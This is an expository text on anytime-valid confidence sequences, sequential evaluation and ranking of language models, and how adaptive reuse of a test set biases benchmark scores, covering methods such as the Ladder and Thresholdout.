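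Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts a fair game with wealth 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α and otherwise plays until item N. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is still 1. If P is the probability of reaching 1/α, the runs that reach it contribute at least P/α to this expectation, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So P/α is at most 1, and P is at most α. The bound doesn't depend on N, so it holds for any number of items.

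At α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. If the true accuracy is 80%, the gambler's wealth typically grows by 2.6% per item. After 96 right answers out of 120 it reaches 21.7, so the evaluator can reject the claim of 70%. The size of the bet affects how soon this happens, but not the 5% limit on the chance of rejecting a true claim. With λ = 1, the gambler would typically lose about 3% of the wealth per item, despite being right that the model's accuracy is above 70%.

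The wealth at a given moment is called an *e-value*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a sequence that keeps this property under every stopping rule. Dividing 1 by the wealth gives a p-value that stays valid however often someone checks it. E-values are easier to combine than p-values. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they all come from the same items, and so is the product of e-values from independent data.

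### From bets to an interval

To get an interval, the evaluator runs a separate account against every possible accuracy m and keeps the values of m whose accounts have never reached 1/α. The interval can miss the true accuracy only if the account against that value reaches 1/α, so the evaluator doesn't need a union bound over the infinitely many accounts.

The gambler doesn't know the best λ in advance, but can divide the money among many strategies. A gambler who is convinced that the accuracy is p multiplies the wealth by p/m after a right answer and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) after a wrong one, which are the ratios in Wald's sequential test. Spreading the initial money evenly over all p from 0 to 1 gives the intervals in the last column:

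| Correct out of 1,000 | Normal, one look | Hoeffding, one look | Betting, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 75.7% to 84.3% | 75.2% to 84.3% |
| 950 | 93.6% to 96.4% | 90.7% to 99.3% | 92.0% to 97.2% |

At a score of 95%, the betting interval is narrower than Hoeffding's, even though Hoeffding's is valid for only one look. This is because the betting interval's width depends on how much the answers actually vary, while Hoeffding's formula always assumes they vary as much as possible.

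Howard and colleagues use exponential bets, which need only a limit on how widely the scores can vary. If S is the number of right answers minus its expected value, the wealth is exp(λS − λ²V/2), where V is n/4 for right-or-wrong scores. Averaging this over a normal distribution of λ produces a formula: with probability at least 1 − α, S stays within

±√((V + ρ) ln((V + ρ) / (ρα²)))

at every sample size. The evaluator fixes the constant ρ beforehand, and it determines where the bound is tightest. Tuned to 10,000 items, the one-sided half-width at α = 0.05 is 1.4 points there, compared with 2.4 for the adaptive Hoeffding inequality. At 1,000 items it is 5.7 points, but at 100 items it is 43, so a badly tuned sequence is useless early on. Howard and colleagues describe another sequence that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample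 size.

In work published in 2024, Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed the direct bets used in the 70% example, with stakes that adapt to the scores so far. According to Hsu and Shekhar's review in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the resulting confidence sequences are narrower than the formula-based ones in both theory and experiments. But there is usually no formula for their width, so an evaluator can't easily work out beforehand how many items are needed.

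*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports a simulation that compared equally good systems after every batch. The ordinary 95% interval led to a false claim of superiority in 16.4% of 10,000 runs, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single look. A simple anytime-valid interval, which used only the range of the scores, led to no false claims. An error rate so far below the permitted level means that the interval was much wider than necessary.

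### Betting on paired differences

Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, betting also takes advantage of how often two models agree. A gambler who bets that A is better than B neither wins nor loses on an item where both are right or both are wrong. Khosravi and Huo show that if A is better by Δ and the models disagree on a share r of the items, the best λ is about Δ/r. With that λ, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about Δ²/(2r) per item.

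In the earlier paired comparison, A is 2 points better and the models disagree on 6% of the items. With the best stake, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 880 items. For twenty models, a Bonferroni correction over all 380 ordered pairs raises the threshold to 380/0.05, or 7,600. At that threshold, a pair with a 2-point gap that disagrees on 15% of items needs about 6,700 items. Maron and Moore's race with separate Hoeffding intervals would need about 90,000. A gambler who has to find the best stake needs somewhat more items than one who starts with it.

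### Scoring one language model

Hsu and Shekhar apply confidence sequences to a new model on a fixed benchmark. They use records of which questions earlier models answered correctly to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly. After each answer, they estimate the model's score as the average prediction plus a correction. The correction is the answer's score (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the prediction for that question, all divided by the number of questions in the benchmark times the probability of having picked that question. This makes the estimate right on average even when the predictions are poor, so poor predictions increase the number of questions needed but don't invalidate the interval.

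Hsu and Shekhar tested this on simulated models and sets of 500 questions. No rule for picking the next question was best in every case, and picking at random was competitive with more elaborate rules. A question that the rule is unlikely to pick gets a very large correction when it comes up, so the gambler has to keep all bets small to avoid going broke. The results are preliminary. The program checks only a grid of 200 or 400 possible accuracies, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this version isn't valid in general. Its coverage was consistent with 95%, but one of the two experiments used only 50 runs per setting to check this.

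*CELEUS* (2026) combines similar techniques and reports reaching a given precision with 54–62% fewer judged answers than its baselines. The method first runs the model on the whole pool of items, so it reduces human or automated judging but not the computation needed to run the model.

*CELEUS* also gives an interval for population accuracy, for a model fixed before anyone draws the pool. It splits the error level α between the confidence sequence for the score on the pool and a Hoeffding bound on the difference between that score and population accuracy. With a pool of 1,000 items and α = 0.05 split equally, the Hoeffding bound adds 4.7 percentage points to each side of the interval, however many of the items the evaluator scores.

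### Ranks on a leaderboard

Khosravi and Huo build a confidence sequence for the ranks of all the models. For each ordered pair, five gamblers bet that the first model is better. Each gambler stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth, ranging from 3% for one gambler to 50% for another, and the gamblers' average wealth is the evidence for the pair. The method then considers every ordering of the models, including ties. If an ordering is true, all the bets it contradicts are fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth across those bets is unlikely ever to reach 1/α. The method permanently discards any ordering for which the average reaches that threshold. It reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common, for example that a model is in the top three.

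The error rate depends only on the average for the true ordering, so the method needs no further correction for the number of orderings. In the simulation with six equally good models and 200 looks, the method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs, compared with 30% and 51% for the two fixed-sample methods.

For a test on real results, Khosravi and Huo used the answers of 395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, revealing the items of each benchmark in random order. The table gives the share of the pairwise differences on the full benchmark that the method had established halfway through:

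| Benchmark | Top twenty models | All 395 models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 86% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 22% | 78% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 2% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0% | 48% |

Most pairs among the 395 models are far apart and easy to separate, whereas the top twenty are close. Dropping a model once its status is clear therefore saves a smaller share of the evaluation among the top twenty. Deciding whether each model belongs in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation for all 395 models and 31% for the top twenty alone. Evaluating all 395 still required about four times as many answers because there were so many more models.

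### Finding the best K models

Many decisions don't require a ranking. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) gives a method for finding the best K models, or for determining whether one particular model is among them. The method keeps a separate betting account against each possible set of K models. If B has scored higher than C so far, the method uses the account against any set that contains C but not B to bet that B will beat C again on the next question. With 15 models and K = 5 there are 3,003 sets, but the method can give a wrong answer only if the account against the true set reaches 1/α, so the threshold stays at 20 however many sets there are.

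On six benchmarks with 15 models each, Kuang and Xia's method needed 41–47% fewer questions than Khosravi and Huo's to find the top five models. On GSM8K, it needed an average of 330 questions instead of 618. A second version puts each question only to the models not yet known to be in or out of the top five. It used 36–38% fewer answers than a version of Khosravi and Huo's method that drops models early.

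Checking whether a single model is in the top three can take far fewer questions than finding all three. In a simulation with 12 models, those ranked third and fourth differed by only half a point. Finding the top three took 88,362 questions on average, while 55 were enough to establish that the best model was among them.

Near-ties limit all such methods. Kuang and Xia prove that if two models tie exactly at the cutoff, a procedure with a 5% error level must run forever with probability at least 90%. Among the top twenty models on MMLU, the fifth leads the sixth by six questions out of 14,042. Kuang and Xia's method named a top five within 10 million questions in all 100 runs and was wrong once. Khosravi and Huo's method finished in one run with its default stakes and in 83 with Kuang and Xia's staking rule, which suggests that the choice of stakes accounts for much of the difference.

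The 10 million questions were drawn at random from MMLU with replacement, which simulates an unlimited supply of new questions. Anyone who only wants to rank the models on MMLU itself can count each model's correct answers on all 14,042 questions. A benchmark of this size is too small to show whether the fifth model would also beat the sixth on new questions.

### Combining evidence across groups of tasks

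Suppose a laboratory compares a new model with its current one on coding, law and arithmetic, and the bets on the new model have reached a wealth of 12, 12 and 0.1. Their average is 8.0 and their product is 14.4, so neither reaches 20. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) explains that averaging works best when the model is better in only one group and multiplying works best when it is better in all of them, but the laboratory doesn't know which case applies.

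They solve this by multiplying the wealths within every possible combination of groups and averaging the results. If the possibilities of one, two and three improved groups get equal weight, the combined wealth in the example is 23.7, enough to conclude that the new model is better in at least one group. To identify a group that improved, the laboratory would also have to reject the hypothesis of no improvement for every combination containing that group, including the group by itself. Neither coding nor law has reached 20 alone, so the laboratory can't yet say which group improved.

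Multiplication requires the groups to be independent, so questions about the same passage must all be in the same group. Dubey and Huo also assume that results follow the same distribution in every improved group, which is unlikely for real task groups. They replayed language-model results as an illustration, but the replay can't confirm the error rate because the true differences are unknown.

### When planned looks are better

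Allowing an evaluator to stop at any time reduces the chance of detecting a small difference. In the earlier comparison with five planned looks at up to 5,000 items, Howard and colleagues' normal mixture, tuned to the last look, would require a lead of 3.04 standard errors at that look. Pocock's rule requires 2.41 and O'Brien and Fleming's 2.04. An evaluator who expects a small difference and can keep to a schedule is therefore better off planning the looks in advance.

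In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed-sample test with α = 0.01 needed 2,676 observations for a 95% chance of detecting a certain effect. The anytime-valid test, used only once at that sample size, had a 73% chance. When it could stop early or continue past 2,676, it always detected the effect eventually and took 1,806 observations on average. That advantage depends on being able to continue, and many benchmarks are too small for that. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of power at a fixed sample size. In its example, a sequential test that has to estimate the effect size along the way has only 47% power.

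Direct evidence on planned looks is less clear. In simulations in *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's methods with 20 looks detected small effects more often than e-values did. But they also exceeded the permitted rate of false findings, which accounts for part of their lead. On the leaderboard data, Khosravi and Huo's method roughly matched or beat the strongest fixed-sample method on five of six benchmarks at a single look halfway through. At earlier planned looks, fixed-sample methods established more.

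If the maximum sample size is known in advance, the threshold can be lower than 1/α. A threshold of 1/α allows for unlimited monitoring, so a study with a fixed end has an error rate below the permitted one. Dubey and Huo simulated a medical trial with ten groups of at most 31 patients, in which the error rate at 1/α was between a third and two fifths of the permitted rate. Thresholds calculated for that trial were 40–52% lower, or about 10 to 12 instead of 20 at α = 0.05.

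Betting methods also limit the choice of test. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that existing anytime-valid methods all seem to require evidence that behaves like a fair game, which many standard tests don't provide. Group sequential methods avoid this requirement but allow only a limited number of looks. Confidence sequences are most useful when nobody knows in advance how many looks there will be or whether more items will follow.

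### Many models and new models

A confidence sequence is valid at every sample size, but only for one model. A laboratory that tracks 100 fixed models still needs Bonferroni's correction, which sets the error level for each sequence to α/100. At 10,000 items, this raises the one-sided half-width of the adaptive Hoeffding inequality from 2.4 to 2.9 points. In a betting method, it raises the threshold for each model from 20 to 2,000. The methods for ranks and for the top K models cover all the models at once and keep the threshold at 1/α, but the evaluator must fix the set of models before the first item.

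These guarantees do not cover a model that developers design after seeing scores on the same items. Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair when the gambler makes it, and bets on items that influenced the design are not fair. A gambler who bets that the new model will answer those items correctly has an advantage even when the odds match its true accuracy, so the gambler's wealth can reach 20 much more often than 5% of the time.

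## Models chosen in the light of earlier scores

Bonferroni's correction requires an interval for each model that is valid on its own. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't guarantee one for a model that a developer chose using scores on the same test items, because the model then depends on those items.

A single step of feedback is enough to show the effect. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items with two equally common answers, and a program guesses at random. Its population accuracy is 50%, and its score has a standard error of 0.5 points. A developer looks at the score and reverses all the program's answers if it is below 50%. The result is still a random guesser on new items, but its score on the test set can't be below 50%, and averages 50.4%. (A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean.)

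### A majority vote of random guessers

A bias of 0.4 points would disappear inside most confidence intervals, but many such biases can add up. The following is a slightly stronger version of a procedure from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015):

1. Score k programs that guess at random.
2. Reverse all the answers of every program that scored below 50%.
3. On each item, give the answer that most of the programs now give, and flip a coin if there is a tie.

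On new items, a majority vote of random guesses is just another random guess, so the final model has a population accuracy of 50%. On a test item, each program is right with probability 0.5 + 0.4/√n after the second step. The number of right votes therefore averages k/2 + 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of √k/2. The surplus over half the votes is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations, so the majority is right on a test item with probability

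Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For n = 10,000, the average scores are as follows. The last column gives Hoeffding's half-width, in percentage points, with a union bound over k + 1 models fixed in advance.

| Guessers (k) | Average score of the vote | Half-width for fixed models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | ±2.0 |
| 400 | 56.3% | ±2.2 |
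| 2,500 | 65.5% | ±2.4 |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | ±2.5 |

With 400 guessers, a typical interval for the vote runs from 54.1% to 58.5%, and it misses the true accuracy of 50% on practically every test set. The intervals for the 400 guessers are valid, because their answers never depended on the items. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that only the last model in such a procedure has to depend on earlier scores, so here one adaptively chosen model out of 401 is enough to break the guarantee.

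Blum and Hardt discard the guessers below 50% instead of reversing them. This leaves half as many votes and changes the 0.8 in the formula to 0.56. They simulated a competition with 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The vote's public score kept improving as they added guessers, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. For the same version, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives scores of 55% when k is a tenth of n and 67% when k equals n, while the formula gives 57% and 71%.

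This can also happen in an ordinary statistical analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes an analyst who checks whether each of d attributes has a positive or negative average in the data, then combines the attributes with those signs. When the data are pure noise, the combination has a true average of zero but appears to have an average of √(2/π) × √(d/n), with the same constant of about 0.8.

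### The same bias from keeping what works

Ordinary model development, in which a developer keeps whatever raises the score, has an effect similar to submitting random guessers. Suppose a model has a population accuracy of 80%, and a developer tries 100 changes to its prompt, one after another, on 10,000 items. Each change affects the results on a different 36 items and is equally likely to fix or break each of them, so none of the changes alters population accuracy. By chance, a change typically gains or loses about 6 items. The developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, so the average gain per change, counting the rejected ones as zero, is 2.4 items. After 100 changes the score has risen by about 2.4 points, to 82.4%, which is more than the 2.0-point error that a union bound over 101 fixed models allows for.

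If the changes affected overlapping sets of items, the gain would usually be smaller, because a later change could undo an earlier lucky one. The developer in this example did nothing unusual. Ullman, in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stresses that such errors can occur without malice or carelessness, even when analysts correctly apply the standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

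Resampling doesn't help either. It redraws items from the same test set, so the majority vote of 400 guessers still scores about 56% on each redraw. Similarly, Smith points out that a separate validation set solves the problem only until someone uses its scores to choose another model.

### Counting every model the developer could have reached

The union bound works again if it covers every model the developer could have tested. Suppose the developer follows a rule, perhaps an unwritten one, that determines the next model from the scores so far. The first model is fixed. It can get anywhere from 0 to n of the n test items right, so there are n + 1 possible scores and at most n + 1 possible second models. Each of those can also have n + 1 scores, so there are at most (n + 1)² possible third models. Mania and colleagues note that there are at most (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models at round k.

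These possibilities form a tree that is fixed before anyone draws the test items. The items determine only which path the developer takes through it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every model in the tree. If the intervals for all these models contain the true accuracies, so do the intervals for the models on the developer's path. The same reasoning makes simultaneous intervals valid for the top scorer among fixed models.

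The last round contains nearly all the models in the tree, so the count for the union bound is practically (n + 1)^(k−1). Putting it into Hoeffding's half-width gives

ε = √(((k − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(2/α)) / (2n)).

For 50 models on 10,000 items at α = 0.05, the half-width is 15.1 points, compared with 1.9 points if the models are fixed in advance. The difference arises because the number of rounds appears directly under the square root instead of inside a logarithm. With k rounds and n items, the half-width is of order √(k ln n / n), so twice as many rounds require about twice as many items to keep the same half-width.

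Intervals for early models don't need to be as wide as those for later ones. If each of the 50 rounds gets an equal share of α, the half-width is 1.9 points for the first model, 2.9 for the second, 6.7 for the tenth and 15.1 for the last.

The developer doesn't have to draw the tree or even know the rule, because the formula uses only the number of possible scores. The formula still holds if the developer uses ideas from elsewhere or makes random choices, as long as these are independent of the test items, because the argument applies to each possible set of outside influences. Other people's scores on the same test set depend on the items, so if a developer reads a public leaderboard before choosing the next model, k has to include every score on it.

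For 50 rounds, the formula gives a much wider margin than the majority vote requires. A vote of 49 guessers has an average bias of 2.2 points, which is slightly more than the ±1.9 margin for fixed models but only a seventh of the formula's 15.1. The vote's bias grows in proportion to √(k/n) while k is small compared with n, so the margin in any valid formula for exact scores must in general grow at least that fast. A better formula could at most remove the logarithm and reduce the constant.

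Similarity between models can again narrow the interval. Mania and colleagues show that k in the half-width can shrink to about √k if the reachable models fall into few enough groups of near-copies. Real models do resemble one another, but the condition also covers the models that the developer would have built if the scores had been different, which nobody can observe.

A simpler alternative is to split the test set and score each model on a fresh part. With 50 parts of 200 items, the half-width for all 50 models is 13.8 points, slightly narrower than from counting the tree. However, the developer must choose the number of parts beforehand and can use each item for only one model.

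Splitting the test set works much better when few of the choices depend on earlier scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) measures adaptivity by the number of rounds, where a round can contain any number of models chosen without using one another's scores. The 400 guessers and their vote take two rounds. If the guessers are scored on 5,000 items and the vote on the other 5,000, the half-width for all 401 models is 3.1 points, and the vote scores about 50%, which is its true accuracy.

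### How much each kind of feedback gives away

The number of reachable models depends on how many different answers the developer can receive. More generally, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the feedback so far fits into b bits, at most 2^b different analyses can follow. If each of them would give a wrong result with probability β on fresh data, the one the analyst performs does so with probability at most 2^b × β.

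For 50 models on 10,000 items at α = 0.05, this gives the following half-widths in percentage points:

| Feedback on each model | Possible answers | Reachable models at round 50 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | ±1.9 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | ±4.4 |
| Score in whole percent | 101 | about 10⁹⁸ | ±10.7 |
| Score to one decimal place | 1,001 | about 10¹⁴⁷ | ±13.1 |
| Exact score | 10,001 | about 10¹⁹⁶ | ±15.1 |
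| Result on every item | 2^10,000 | no useful limit | no guarantee |

Pass-or-fail answers reduce the half-width the most. If nearly all the answers are "fail", there are even fewer possible histories. The Ladder, a rule for running leaderboards, and one version of the reusable holdout are both based on this idea.

Rounding scores to whole percentages reduces the half-width from 15.1 to 10.7 points, but it does not prevent a majority vote from inflating the score. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote still has a bias of order √(k/n) if the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. After rounding, about two thirds of the guessers have a reported score of exactly 50%. An analyst can leave those out, reverse the answers of the guessers below 50%, and take the majority vote. With 400 guessers, this vote scores 56.8% on average, slightly more than with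 unrounded scores, because the guessers closest to 50% contributed mostly noise.

The original vote needs only one bit per guesser, whether the score is below 50%, so pass-or-fail answers would be enough. With 400 such answers, the half-width from counting is 11.9 points, about twice the actual bias of 6.3. Coarse feedback thus allows a tighter provable guarantee, but hundreds of coarse answers can still bias the score substantially.

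Exact scores also allow a more direct strategy in competitions where participants submit a list of answers. A participant can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls by 1/n. On a two-class test set, n + 1 submissions reveal every label and so allow a score of 100%, whereas a majority vote of n guessers reaches only 79%. Feldman and colleagues cite results, going back to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi in 1963, that reduce the number of submissions to the order of n/log n. Rounding scores to a tenth of a percent stops the one-answer-at-a-time method on 10,000 items, because one answer changes the score by only a hundredth of a percent.

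Developers who see one model's item-level results on a two-class test set can work out every label, so their second model can score 100%. The counting formula then gives a half-width of at least 59 percentage points, however large the test set is. Paired comparisons need item-level results, but whoever runs the evaluation can calculate the paired interval and give developers only the conclusion.

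The counting argument also requires a limited number of possible scores. Right-or-wrong accuracy has n + 1 possible values, but an average of arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1 can have infinitely many. Smith describes an extreme case in which the later decimals of the first score encode the entire test set, so the analyst can construct a second function that equals 1 on every test item and 0 almost everywhere else. An evaluator using a measure such as the average probability that a model assigns to the right answer has to round the score before applying the formula.

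Two-class test sets are the worst case for this kind of bias. Feldman and colleagues show that with m equally plausible answers per item, producing the same bias takes at least about m times as many scores, provided there are fewer than roughly n/m scores. They also tried to inflate the score of an ordinary model with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. Their best attack focused on the model's two top-ranked labels for each image and gained about 3 points after 5,000 scores, where the two-class formula would give 10. They suggest counting only the items whose answers are hard to predict, and only the plausible answers for those items, which makes a real benchmark effectively smaller but also less exposed to this bias.

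### What no efficient method can do

If the organiser reports exact scores, a determined participant can invalidate the guarantee with about n submissions. The organiser could respond differently, for example by adding noise to each score. Research on such methods considers *statistical queries*, which are requests for a population average such as a model's accuracy. A method with n items must answer every query to within a fixed margin, say 0.1, even if each query depends on the earlier answers.

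In 2014, Dwork and colleagues showed that a simple method that adds random noise can answer about n² such queries. They also found a method that can answer exponentially many, but its running time grows with the number of items that could possibly exist, which makes it impractical for images or text. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no efficient method can, in general, accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. Their proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and on which much of modern cryptography depends. Under the same assumption, Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), so the simple noisy method answers close to the largest number of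 queries that any efficient method can answer in general.

The proof constructs an analyst who defeats every efficient method:

1. The analyst creates a population of, for example, 2,000n items, each containing its own secret key. The test set is a random sample of n of them.
2. The analyst encrypts the queries so that evaluating a query on an item requires that item's key. The method has the keys for its own n items and can't read the query's values on any others.
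3. The method's answers therefore have to depend on its own items, and after about n² queries they reveal which items those are. This step uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers developed to trace pirated films to the customers who leaked them.
4. The analyst asks a query that equals 1 on the revealed items and 0 on all others. The method sees only ones and can't distinguish this query from one that equals 1 everywhere. The true average is at most 1/2,000.

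The n² figure applies to answers with carefully chosen noise and a fixed margin of error, so it is not a safe allowance for ordinary test sets. For 10,000 items, n² is 100 million, yet a vote of 400 guessers is enough to make the usual correction fail. Smaller margins need far more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, known efficient methods need about √k/τ² items to answer k queries to within τ, which is a million items for 10,000 queries and a margin of one percentage point. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists as an open question whether about √k/τ + 1/τ² items, or 20,000 in this example, could be enough.

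The noise is also necessary. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after about n queries, up to logarithmic factors. Rounding and fixed pass marks are deterministic, so neither can guarantee every analyst accurate answers to many more than n queries.

The hardness results show that there is some population and some analyst for which every efficient method fails. They don't imply that a test set becomes unreliable after n² models. Ordinary developers aren't trying to identify the test items, as the analyst in the proofs does, and photographs and exam questions don't contain the secret keys that the proofs rely on.

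Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, raise the related objection that the analyst in the original proofs chooses the population, and so already knows it and has no reason to ask questions about it. They prove the n² limit again for an analyst without this advance knowledge, under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible, but their population still contains planted keys.

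The kind of data also affects how many queries are safe. If the test set is much larger than the number of possible items, it closely resembles the population and every query is safe. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) gives a computationally efficient method for populations that are sufficiently spread out relative to a known reference distribution. The number of items it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. To use it on a benchmark of photographs, however, an evaluator would first have to know a suitable reference distribution.

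The hardness results imply that no efficient procedure can guarantee accurate scores for every population and every developer over an unlimited number of rounds. To avoid this limit, an efficient procedure has to assume something about the data or the developer, or guarantee less. The Ladder guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate, not that every model's score is, so the hardness results don't apply to it. These results also don't show how much bias ordinary developers actually cause. The most direct way to measure that is to score their models on newly collected items.

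## Limiting what the test set reveals

The surest remedy for adaptive choice is a fresh test set in every round. Each model is then fixed before its test items are drawn, so the ordinary interval applies even if developers have studied every question and answer from earlier rounds. The drawback is the amount of data required. To estimate the accuracies of 50 successive models to within 2 points, all at once with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound require 9,500 items per model, or 475,000 in total. A single model would need 4,600. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that the data needed grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and they treat this as the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat.

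Competitions usually compromise by revealing only some scores while they are running. Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, divides the hidden labels into a public part, used for the scores shown during the competition, and a private part, used once for the final ranking. The private part works like a fresh test set. The public scores lack that protection, so Kaggle mainly relies on limiting how often a team can submit.

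### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed to keep reusing the same items but to publish less about them. Their method, the Ladder, has one setting, a step size η. For each new model, the organiser does the following:

1. Score the model on all n items.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

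With a step of one point, a series of submissions might look like this:

| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 78% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 78% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 79% |

The developer can't tell that the second model was slightly better than the first and the third was much worse. The Ladder doesn't report accurate scores for models that don't clearly improve on the best one so far.

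The proof counts reachable models, as for exact scores, but finds far fewer of them. The published score can rise at most about 1/η times, which is 20 times for a step of 5 points, however many models the developer submits. Anyone who knows when it rose, and to what values, can reconstruct the whole published history, because every other round repeated the previous value. For k models there are at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) such histories, compared with about (n + 1)^(k−1) for exact scores. The number of models has moved from the exponent to the base, so a union bound over all the histories is affordable. With probability at least 1 − α, the published score is always within

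η + √(((1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + ln(2/α)) / (2n))

of the highest population accuracy among the models submitted so far.

A small step keeps the first term low but allows many histories, which raises the second. The best compromise gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 items and α = 0.05, choosing the best step each time, the margins in percentage points are:

| Models | Fixed in advance | Ladder | Exact scores |
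|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±1.9 | ±14.6 | ±15.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±16.2 | ±67.8 |
| 1,000,000 | ±3.0 | ±19.0 | no guarantee |

The Ladder's margin hardly grows with the number of models, but it is large even for a few. The best step for 1,000 models is about 5.5 points, so the leaderboard might not show a real improvement of 5 points. On a benchmark where the leading models are a point apart, the leaderboard would almost never change.

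Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many items, instead of the usual four. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the error to order 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many items. He also showed that any further improvement in this rate would lead to better methods for general adaptive queries, where progress had stalled. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can have an error below order √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

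### An attack and a real competition

For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with one standard error of the paired difference, so the organiser publishes a new score if it beats the old one by more than that amount. This standard error is small when the models are similar, so the leaderboard can show much smaller improvements. However, the guarantee is weaker. One standard error corresponds to a significance level of only about 0.15, and Blum and Hardt call the test "primarily heuristic" because it ignores both adaptive choice and the number of comparisons.

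They tried this version in their simulated competition with 4,000 public labels. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can submit 1,000 random guessers, discard those that score below 50%, and reach about 61% with a majority vote of the rest. The Ladder reveals only which guessers set a new record. Each record makes the next one less likely, so 1,000 guessers set only about seven, which leaves the attacker about seven votes to combine. In the simulation, the Ladder's published score was no further from 50% than the luckiest single guesser's score would be, about 52.6% for 1,000 guessers.

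The other test used real submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition, in which 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items and the private one 8,400. Blum and Hardt recalculated both leaderboards with the Ladder. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard, and three moved by one or two places on the public one. These changes were smaller than the noise. When Blum and Hardt compared the public leader with the next nine submissions on the private data, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it after a Bonferroni correction.

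The competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already accurate, but not that it prevents overfitting from distorting one. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing ordinary scores, and they might have submitted different models if they had received less feedback.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a more recent test with 200 items and 8,000 adaptive queries. An attacker who saw exact scores pushed the gap between reported and true performance to about twice the permitted limit in all 20 runs. With the Ladder the gap was zero, and rounding the scores worked just as well against this attack.

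### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues developed a method for a developer who also has a training set. The developer may do anything with the training set but can reach the test set, or "holdout", only through a program called Thresholdout. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget B. For each model, the program does the following:

1. Calculate the model's score on the training set and on the test set.
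2. Add random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training score.
4. If they differ by more, return the test score plus noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Developers can calculate the training score themselves, so they learn from step 3 only that it is roughly right. They learn a test score only when a model has overfitted the training set.

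The noise makes the program *differentially private*, a property originally developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in the data changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Publishing an exact score violates this, because replacing one item can change the score from 80.00% to 79.99%, which reduces the probability of publishing 80.00% from 1 to 0. Dwork and colleagues add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e with each additional distance σ from the centre. Replacing one of n items moves the score by at most 1/n, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(nσ)). With 10,000 items and σ equal to one percentage point, the density changes by at most about 1%.

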